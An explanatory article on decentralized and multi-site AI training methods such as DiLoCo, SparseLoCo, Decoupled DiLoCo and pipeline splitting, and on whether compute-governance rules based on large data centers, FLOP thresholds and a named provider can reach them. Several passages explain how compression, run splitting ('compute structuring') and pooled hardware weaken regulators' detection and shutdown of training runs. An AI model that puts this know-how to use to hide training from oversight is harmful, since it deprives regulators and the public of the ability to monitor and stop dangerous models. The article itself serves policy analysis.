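# Decentralized AI training and inference networks and the reach of compute governance

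## Why AI rules look for large data centers and a named provider

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centers that supply the computing power, or "compute", needed to build and run it. The idea entered law in 2023 and 2024, when the United States and then the European Union attached duties to models whose training takes more than a set number of calculations. At that time, a handful of companies trained the most capable language models in very large data centers full of specialized chips, so a regulator could start with those data centers to learn what models were coming.

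Start-ups have also trained language models on chips spread across several continents and connected by ordinary internet connections, and some networks now pay strangers in cryptocurrency to train models or to answer queries with them. Decentralized training means training on machines that belong to many independent owners, with little or no central control. Whether rules written for large data centers can cover it depends partly on how training works.

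### Training, and why the chips need fast links

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training software feeds in a batch of text, measures how far off the predictions were, and computes the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Together, these corrections are called the gradient. The software adjusts all the weights slightly, then repeats the cycle with new batches many thousands of times.

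Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every batch, the groups exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Models too big for one chip's memory must also be split up. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix calculation across several chips, and pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different machines, which data passes through in order. Both send data between chips in the middle of a step, so they need fast links even more than data parallelism does.

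*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at once, with links of 400 gigabits per second between them. At two bytes per number, a full gradient for that model is 810 gigabytes. A single link can carry that in about 16 seconds, and a cluster has thousands of links to share the load. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would need 18 hours to send the gradient for one batch.

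Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, work through a less extreme example. If a batch takes four seconds to compute and one second to synchronize, the chips lose 20% of their time to communication, which is tolerable. If synchronizing the copies over the public internet takes 60 seconds, the chips do useful work for only four seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. At that rate, nobody would train a large model outside a data center. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let the copies exchange far less data, and the feasibility of decentralized training depends on how well those methods work.

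### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. A standard estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, has a short derivation of the six. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per weight and token. Working backward from the error costs four more: two to pass the error signal to the layer before, and two to find the correction for the weight itself.

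Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For the large Llama 3 model, whose training text *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) puts at 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That much computation would take one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed roughly 2,900 years, or 16,000 of them a little over two months.

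The formula is approximate. It omits, for instance, the computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at one time. More important for governance, it doesn't depend on where the hardware is or who owns it. A run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the same size in one building as in five hundred, so a FLOP threshold covers both, at least on paper. But N and D, or an honest count of chips and hours, are hard to obtain when no single company keeps the records.

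### The case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the argument most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They start from the inputs to AI development. Data and algorithms are intangible, and once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical, and while one developer is using a chip, no other developer can use it.

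From this, Sastry's group derives four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. The group cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Sastry's group rated compute "high" on all four properties, but did not rate data, algorithms or human talent "high" on any of them.

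A government can use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing power toward some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and a new administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. To count as a cluster, the machines had to be housed in a single data center.

The report acknowledges that an operator might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data center does not reveal what runs in it. It also acknowledges that training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The report discusses decentralized training mostly in footnotes and caveats, as something that might undermine detectability if it became viable. In February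 2024 Sastry and colleagues called training on a massively decentralized scale "currently technically infeasible".

They also had an answer in case that changed. The compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls each year, but as long as bigger training runs yield better models, the best models will still come from the few developers who can afford the biggest runs. This is a good answer if a regulator cares mainly about the most capable models. It helps much less if the concern is a fixed level of capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, because more and more people can reach that level regardless of what the most capable models can do.

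Engineers who want to break the concentration use the same argument to support decentralization. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the four properties and says that a decentralized training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly".

### Four assumptions that can fail separately

Turning the case for compute governance into working rules requires four further assumptions. They are best considered separately because a new training method can undermine one without affecting the others.

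A frontier training run must take place at a site large enough to find, and tools for monitoring known sites are improving. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data on facilities' power draw to identify at least 96% of undisguised synchronous training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. But this method requires a power meter at the facility, so whoever installs it must already know which building to monitor.

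The compute must also be countable as one run. If a developer splits a job evenly among five cloud companies, each company sees only a fifth of it, which may fall below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and think investigators could perhaps detect it from how much data a group of chips sends and to which addresses, but hardly without cloud companies sharing information with each other. Even for ordinary runs, regulators have had to trust developers' counts. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

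Someone also has to be legally responsible for the model. In EU law this is the provider, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes existing compute rules as aimed at a developer who owns or rents the machines for one long, costly and geographically concentrated computation. Regulators can locate and fine such a developer. When a hundred people lend their machines to a run, the parties who might be held responsible include the author of the software, whoever chose the training data, the owners of the chips and whoever publishes the finished weights. It is far from clear that a duty written for one of them would fit any of the others.

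The last assumption is that someone can switch the model off. A company that keeps its weights private can stop serving the model, and a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer. Open weights, meaning parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, already weaken this control because no one can recall the copies. Kryś and colleagues argue that some control remains, because running a powerful model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in clusters that most people cannot afford, and a regulator can act on those clusters. They warn that a peer-to-peer network with no central server might remove that point of intervention too.

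### One owner with many sites, or many owners

Two different ways of organizing AI training use the same technical methods, and policy discussions often treat them as one. Kryś and colleagues distinguish them by who coordinates the work. In what they call "distributed" training, or multi-site training, one organization trains one model across several distant data centers. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they contrast with Grok 3, a model xAI trained in one place. "Decentralised" training pools machines from a community of contributors. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents.

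Terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check what each one means. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* applies the term "decentralized" to both "organizational" and "community-driven" arrangements. Its example of the organizational kind is Llama 3, which Meta trained on its own chips.

Companies split training across sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and his co-authors put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply at a single site. Splitting a run this way weakens the first two assumptions but does not eliminate them. A site handling a tenth of a 5-gigawatt run would still draw 500 megawatts and be very conspicuous, and the company would know the run's total even if no outsider did. The company also remains the provider and can stop the run at any time. Pooling machines from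 many owners, by contrast, puts all four assumptions in doubt.

How far these rules fail depends on how decentralized a project is, and projects often use the word "decentralized" to describe what they aim to become. A run can have scattered hardware and still depend on one server that merges everyone's updates, or on one organization that admits participants, assigns tasks and watches for faults. In either case, a regulator has someone to contact. Kryś and his co-authors found in mid-2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized, and their conference slides marked the absence of a central coordinator as still "to be achieved". They also doubted that pooled machines would overtake the big companies, which have far more chips and can adopt any useful method themselves.

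### Why running a model raises a different question

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass, about 2 × N FLOP per token, and no gradient, so separate copies of a model have nothing to synchronize. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, so a model's inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Popular models pass that point, which is why inference takes most of the world's AI compute even though a single answer takes very little. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

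Training gains a great deal from being in one place, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) observes, while inference moves easily between locations. Small-scale inference hardly needs a data center. Kryś et al. note that a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

Regulators who control training can decide whether a model is built at all, and they have a single event to watch, which happens before any harm. To control inference, they must repeatedly check who is using the model and for what, often when the developer, the hosting company and the user don't know one another. Sastry and colleagues wanted rules on development because they doubted that anyone could find every deployment, given that one copy needs little compute and the weights spread easily through theft or downloads. If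 training moves out of regulators' reach, they are left with controlling inference, which compute governance was least able to police.

Training-compute thresholds can also miss capability gained from extra inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷, though he adds that many techniques stop improving well before that point. He writes that a training threshold regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". The trend toward more inference also helps control in one way. If good answers take a lot of computing, a free copy of the weights is less useful to someone without many chips.

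Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that developers use to improve reasoning, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and a scoring rule grades them before the weights change. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio at up to a thousand forward passes for each backward pass. Producing the attempts is inference, so machines with modest memory and ordinary internet connections can do it and send back just the text and the scores. From outside, a computer helping to train a model this way would look much like one answering customers' questions.

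## Experiments on training with little communication

In low-communication training, each node (a self-contained group of chips) trains its own copy of the model on many batches before exchanging anything with the others. The copies diverge in the meantime, so researchers have had to find out how long a node can train alone before the merged model gets worse, and how far they can shrink the message it then sends.

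Most of this research builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) used it to train small language models on eight nodes that exchanged data once every 500 steps, and the models performed about as well as ones trained normally. The researchers reasoned that several moderately sized clusters are easier to find than a single very large one.

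### How one round works

DiLoCo adapts federated averaging, a technique from 2017 for training a shared model on many mobile phones while each phone's data stays where it is. Training proceeds in rounds of five steps:

1. Every node starts from the same weights and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains alone for H batches. These are the inner steps. The node uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which sets the size of each weight's change partly from a running average of past gradients.
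3. The node subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, or "outer gradient" in some papers.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round, and every node loads the result.

For M nodes in round t, this gives three equations:

Δₘ = θ(t−1) − θₘ(t)

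Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ)

Here θ(t−1) stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θₘ(t) for node m's weights after its inner steps, and Δₘ for its pseudo-gradient.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 2.00 and two nodes move it to 1.90 and 1.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 1.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer goes further. It uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of earlier rounds, so that a weight picks up speed when successive rounds push it the same way. In the usual formulation, with the settings that Douillard's group chose,

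v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

If v starts at zero, the first round takes the weight to about 1.89, slightly past the value either node had reached. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and an Adam optimizer for this step, and both did poorly. They suspect that momentum helps because each pseudo-gradient sums up hundreds of steps.

The last step has little theoretical support. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual justification for gradient descent doesn't fully apply. Douillard's group was encouraged by earlier experiments on merging models. When several copies start from the same weights and then train separately, a model with weights between theirs is often good too. The group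 had to test whether that still holds after 500 steps on different data.

### The original result

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, and then continued from that point in several ways. With DiLoCo, eight nodes each ran 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The results are in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each point, so lower is better.

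| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Exchange between nodes | Relative time | Relative compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node, normal batch | None | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times larger | Every step | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | None | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |
| DiLoCo, eight nodes | Every 500 steps | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |

With equal compute, data and time, DiLoCo slightly beat data parallelism. But a single node that took eight times as many steps, with the same total compute, did better than either. DiLoCo saves time by working in parallel, but it improves the model less per unit of compute than slower sequential training. Douillard's group lists this inefficiency among the method's limitations.

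When the group started DiLoCo from random weights instead of a partly trained model, which might have made the task easier, the final perplexity was only about 0.1 worse. They also sorted the text into clusters so that each node saw different material, and the final model was about as good as with a random split. Lengthening the rounds from 50 to 1,000 inner steps cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity by 2.9%.

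Two smaller tests matter more than the headline figure for anyone hoping to train on volunteers' machines. In one, the group dropped half of all updates at random, and perplexity rose by 2.1% in the harder case with uneven data. In the other, they changed the number of nodes during training, for instance from four to eight or the reverse. The final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when it was available. A run can apparently continue as machines join and leave, which makes it harder to stop by removing a few of them.

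The group also tested models of 60 million and 400 million parameters. DiLoCo's advantage over a single node grew with size, from 4.3% to 7.5%, but it used eight times as much compute as the single node. The trend is therefore weak evidence about how DiLoCo would compare with data parallelism in larger models. The group measured time in training steps because they considered exchanges rare enough to ignore, but the time spent on exchanges may be significant on a slow connection.

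### How long one exchange takes

The research institute Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), puts the typical consumer upload speed at 60 megabits per second. It calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) at that speed would take about 5,000 years if the nodes exchanged full gradients after every batch.

For a smaller model with 10 billion parameters, the pseudo-gradient at 32 bits per parameter is 320 billion bits, or 40 gigabytes. Uploading it at 60 megabits per second takes about 89 minutes, or about 22 minutes at 8 bits per parameter. A node can shrink the upload much more by sending only one number in every 64. If it uses 2 bits for the number and 12 for its position in a block of 4,096, it sends 14 bits in place of 64 × 32 = 2,048. The message is then 146 times smaller than the original and uploads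 in just under 37 seconds.

A 37-second wait matters less the longer the node trains between exchanges. If it trains for H steps of s seconds each and the exchange takes c seconds, the node spends a fraction H × s / (H × s + c) of its time computing. The table assumes four-second steps, as in the example from Kryś and colleagues, and counts only the upload. Downloading the merged result would add to the wait.

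| Message | Upload time | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter | 89 minutes | 0.07% | 27% |
| 8 bits per parameter | 22 minutes | 0.3% | 60% |
| Compressed 146 times | 37 seconds | 10% | 98% |

On a household connection, the chips would be idle most of the time with DiLoCo's long rounds alone, and 90% of the time with even strong compression alone. Using both nearly eliminates the idle time for a model of this size. Upload time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would need a faster connection or more computation per round.

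### Making the message smaller

The 8-bit version in the table uses quantization, which means storing each number with less precision. One later version of DiLoCo used 4-bit messages in training, even though four bits allow only 16 different values. Some researchers have gone down to one bit, but Epoch AI notes that they have yet to show it works at scale.

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. A node may send only the largest (top-k sparsification) or a random selection. Both quantization and sparsification discard information. Always discarding the small numbers could do lasting damage, because a weight that needs a small change in every round would never get one.

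Error feedback deals with this by having the node save whatever it didn't send and add it to the next round's values. Suppose two weights have pseudo-gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, and the node can send only one of them. It sends the 0.5 and keeps the 0.3. If the next round produces the same values, the second weight has 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 waiting and the first has 0.5, so the node sends the 0.6. The second weight gets its full correction, though half of it arrives one round late. DeMo, an optimizer from the start-up Nous Research, similarly lets small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

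SparseLoCo applies sparsification, quantization and error feedback to DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients. Covenant AI chose it to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, a much harder test than the laboratory experiments that introduced most of these techniques. An earlier method, CocktailSGD, combined quantization with sparsification on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to new tasks.

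Epoch AI estimates that such a combination could, in theory, let the connections used for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 support a model eight times larger. INTELLECT-1 used 8-bit messages and 100 inner steps. Going to 4 bits would halve the message, and sending a quarter of the numbers would cut it by another factor of four. Epoch AI expects each technique to reduce quality modestly and warns that developers have not tried many of them together or at scale. The losses may well add up, or one technique may interfere with another.

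Compression also weakens the traffic analysis that Kryś and colleagues hoped might expose a divided run. In the example above, each node would upload about 270 megabytes roughly every half hour, about as much as a short video call uses. An investigator could still examine when the messages are sent or where they go, but would learn very little from their volume.

### Training while the data is in transit

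DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data that nodes send but not the peak, because every node sends a complete update all at once at the end of each round and then waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses both problems. A later Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), describes how the nodes divide the weights into fragments and synchronize them at different points in the round. With 24 fragments, the 22-minute upload in the 10-billion-parameter example becomes 24 uploads of less than a minute each.

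The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version when it arrives a few steps later. It is slightly out of date by then, but short delays have very little effect on the model's quality. The original developers recommended a delay of at most five steps. Epoch AI estimates that, combined with 4-bit messages, these methods reduce bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

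*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a less encouraging test on slower links. The test used a reimplementation of Streaming DiLoCo's overlap, without the fragments or quantization, and measured the share of time the chips spent computing. At 100 megabits per second, that share was 36% with or without a five-step overlap. At 200 megabits per second, it was 53% without the overlap and 54% with it. One training run with the overlap, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, became unstable and failed after about 900 steps.

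The gain was small because the overlap hid only five steps of a much longer exchange. If the chips are busy 36% of the time and a round has 100 inner steps, the exchange lasts about as long as 178 steps. Fragments would help, since each would have its own five-step window. But at 100 megabits even a perfect overlap couldn't keep the chips constantly busy, because the connection would need 178 steps' worth of time to carry what the nodes produce in 100. They would be busy at most about 56% of the time. At 200 megabits the exchange takes about 89 steps, which would just fit within a round. The test therefore shows only that overlap can't replace compression on the slowest connections, not that Streaming DiLoCo fails over ordinary internet connections. The researchers concluded that splitting the weights into fragments was crucial to keeping the original method stable.

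### Nodes that are slow or fail

In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all nodes must stay in sync, so the slowest one holds up the rest and a failure can stop them all. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this constraint by having each node train continuously and report its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits for a minimum number of nodes, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more can join. It then merges what it has received and sends the result to all nodes.

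A node that has processed more text since its last update gets more weight in the merge. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team computes this weight as

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

so a node counts for more if it has processed many tokens, and also if it processed them in large batches.

The team tested Decoupled DiLoCo on a 5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, with simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight nodes had a goodput of 88%. Ordinary data parallelism reached 58% when it could continue without the failed machines and 27% when it had to stop for each failure. Average scores on text benchmarks were almost the same, at 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7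 for data parallelism. On image tasks, the scores were 58.6 and 59.4.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%, which makes the gain look larger than a comparison with the better form of ordinary training would. The 1.2 million chips were simulated, and the physical experiments used on the order of a thousand.

The syncer needed to wait briefly for slower nodes. The team mixed two types of Google's AI chips, one of them up to 18% slower, and added random differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight nodes, goodput was 84%. When it went ahead as soon as one node was ready, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because it was usually merging one node at a time. A short wait brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%. These chips differed far less in speed than a collection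 of strangers' computers would.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use spare machines that are available for only part of a run. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team intermittently raised the number of nodes from 4 to 16. Training finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data parallelism using the same extra machines. When the team added only one node, data parallelism became 7% slower because bringing in the extra node took more time than it saved.

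In probably the most practical demonstration, Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. This is the company's own account. Google chose those speeds because companies can get them from existing connections between data centers, without building a special network. They are still 33 to 83 times the household upload speed in the earlier example. A simulation with eight data centers required 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism, but that is still 14 times the household speed.

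Decoupled DiLoCo matters for compute governance mainly because it makes multi-site training easier. A company could spread a run over more and smaller sites, or add older chips that it might otherwise retire, which would make the whole run harder for an outside observer to see. The company itself would have good records for estimating the run's total FLOP, because the syncer, the machine that coordinates the run, receives step and token counts from every node. But the syncer runs on ordinary processors, so an inspector who looked only for AI chips could miss it.

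### The price of adding nodes

A training run that uses hardware from many owners will usually need more than eight nodes, so the effect of adding nodes on quality matters. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 16.23 on one node to 14.91 on sixteen, but each added node also brought more data and compute. Charles and colleagues, a team of Google researchers, removed that advantage by fixing the total number of tokens at 20 per parameter and dividing each batch among the nodes, so that eight nodes together did the same amount of work as one.

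They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each. The nodes exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how far DiLoCo's final loss, the average prediction error, was above or below that of ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
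| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More nodes make the model worse at every size, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. With two nodes, it disappears by 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues used the smaller models to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. When they trained these larger models, DiLoCo on two nodes beat data parallelism, as they had predicted. Surprisingly, the periodic outer step also improved the result at all seven sizes with a single node (first column), even though there was no other node to exchange data with.

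A 1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. In ordinary training, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the compute and reduced the loss by only 5.4%. On this basis, Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Interpolating between the published losses suggests that this factor depends on model size, at about 1.6 for the model with 335 million parameters and about 1.4 for the one with 2.4 billion.

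If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the required compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a centralized run. Epoch AI gives this figure and calls the reasoning naive. The extrapolation goes far beyond the eight nodes that Charles's team tested. In their data, the penalty also rose with the number of nodes but fell with model size, and a run with 10,000 nodes would presumably train a much larger model. On the other hand, their rounds were short, and the penalty could be higher with an exchange every 500 steps, as a household connection would require.

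If a decentralized run needs 1.5 times as much compute as a centralized run to reach the same level of ability, it will cross a training-compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, with a less capable model. The threshold would then be somewhat stricter for decentralized developers, provided that someone measured their compute.

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo tolerates much larger batches than data parallelism, which lets developers use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps. But they estimated training times for slow networks using an idealized model of computation and communication, rather than measuring them in runs over such networks.

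### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo requires every node to hold a complete copy of the model. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and two running averages. A 10-billion-parameter model would need 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100. Each node would therefore have to be a group of expensive chips, which would exclude most people who might lend a computer.

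Pipeline parallelism avoids this, because each node holds only a few of the model's layers. Ryabinin and colleagues proposed a decentralized form, SWARM, in 2023. Data has to move forward and back between the nodes in every step, so they can't work independently for long, and the method at first seems very poorly suited to slow connections.

According to Epoch AI, the square-cube law makes the arrangement more practical than it looks. A layer's width, d, is the number of values it passes on for each token. The layer's weights form tables whose sides are proportional to d, so the computation per token grows with d², while the data sent grows only with d. Doubling the width therefore doubles the computation per byte sent.

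A standard layer of width d has roughly 12 × d² weights, or about 200 million when d is 4,096. Training takes six operations per weight, or 1.2 billion per token. For every token, the node sends 4,096 numbers forward and another 4,096 back, about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A connection of 60 megabits per second can carry this for about 460 tokens a second, so the node has about 0.55 trillion operations a second to do for each layer it holds. Doubling the width raises this to 1.1 trillion. An H100 in ordinary use can do about 400 trillion, so wider layers help but still leave a node on a household connection almost entirely idle.

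Protocol Models, a method from the start-up Pluralis Research, addresses the remaining gap by compressing the data passed between layers. It restricts each layer's output to a small subspace, a limited set of the possible directions. If 41 directions suffice for a layer 4,096 wide, a node can send 41 numbers and the next node can reconstruct the rest. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to a hundredfold. In the example above, this would raise the available work to 55 trillion operations a second per layer, and a node with eight layers could keep an H100 busy. However, the restriction limits the information that can pass between layers, so it might also limit what the model learns.

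Pluralis has used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model with a design similar to Llama's, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. Other groups have split the parallel sections of mixture-of-experts models across nodes. Each token passes through only a few of these sections.

Splitting the model also affects who controls it. In a DiLoCo run, every participant has the full weights at the end of each round and can keep or publish them. In a pipeline, a participant may only ever hold a few layers, which are useless alone. That could prevent any one participant from leaking the model, but it could also leave a regulator with no single party able to hand over or delete the weights.

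### From laboratory runs to machines owned by strangers

The experiments used little compute compared with the thresholds that trigger legal duties. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the main DiLoCo experiment took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the 10-billion-parameter test by Charles's team about 1.2 × 10²². Google's 5-billion-parameter test took about 3 × 10²², or 0.3% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The favorable trend with model size makes it reasonable to expect the methods to work in larger models, but most of the evidence for that trend comes from two to eight nodes. Douillard and colleagues used up to 64 nodes in one test of a 150-million-parameter model and found little benefit beyond eight.

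The more serious gap is that the Google experiments did not test untrusted machines, since one organization controlled them all. The failures were updates that arrived late or not at all, which the methods handle well. A stranger's machine may also send false updates, either because it is faulty or because its owner wants to sabotage the model or be paid for work the machine hasn't done.

Plain averaging does not protect against this. If seven of eight nodes send a pseudo-gradient of 0.08 for some weight and the eighth sends −8, the average is −0.93, which moves the merged weight far in the wrong direction. Decoupled DiLoCo's weighting adds another vulnerability because it relies on the number of tokens each node reports, so a dishonest node could increase its influence by overstating that number.

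Long rounds also make cheating harder to detect. The direct way to check a pseudo-gradient is to repeat the training that produced it, so checking 500 inner steps takes another 500 steps on the same data. Checking every node this way would double the computation for the run. A network of strangers therefore needs either a way to tell real work from fake with less computation or an organizer who decides whom to let in.

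## Training runs completed across many sites

A company that splits a run among its own data centers can trust every machine, so it needs no defense against cheating. Google wrote in its 2024 technical report that it had trained Gemini 1.5 on several groups of 4,096 chips in more than one data center. Kryś and colleagues use GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, as their example of multi-site training. Neither company has published the number of sites, the speed of the links between them or the total FLOP, and outsiders can't tell whether either used a method like DiLoCo.

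Far larger networks of this kind are under construction. Epoch AI describes how Microsoft, Google and other large companies are building gigawatt-scale data centers and linking them into what the networking industry calls "scale-across" networks. The links are dedicated fiber-optic cables, which avoid most of the bandwidth problems of the public internet. The buildings and their power supplies are public knowledge, but there is no public record of which models a company trains across them, so a regulator could find every site in such a network and still not know whether two of them were being used for the same training run.

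The decentralized projects publish much more, usually including the weights, because they want to attract contributors. Their reports show in fair detail what independent owners have managed to train together.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, with approved participants

Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in November 2024. The company trained it on one trillion tokens in 42 days, which comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 providers of computing power, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and some people identified only by online handles.

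INTELLECT-1 had many owners, but each of its nodes was a data-center server with eight H100 chips. The run began with four nodes and reached a maximum of 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers on three continents. The connections between them carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, at least eight times the typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

With DiLoCo, each round of 100 inner steps took 38 minutes. The time the nodes then needed to synchronize depended mainly on distance.

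| Location of the nodes | Median time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Some global exchanges took twice as long as the median, and fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The software measured the speed of every link in the background and kept rearranging the order in which nodes passed data along.

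Nodes joined and left during the run without much trouble, except when four of twelve dropped out at once. Training then became unstable, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. DiLoCo had tolerated the random loss of half of all updates in Google's experiments, so a sudden and lasting loss of a third of the machines seems harder to absorb. An authority that shut down several contributors on the same day could have set the run back, but the remaining nodes could have continued from the saved copy. The authority would have had more effect by going to Prime Intellect, which chose the participants, or to Tailscale, whose private network connected all the nodes.

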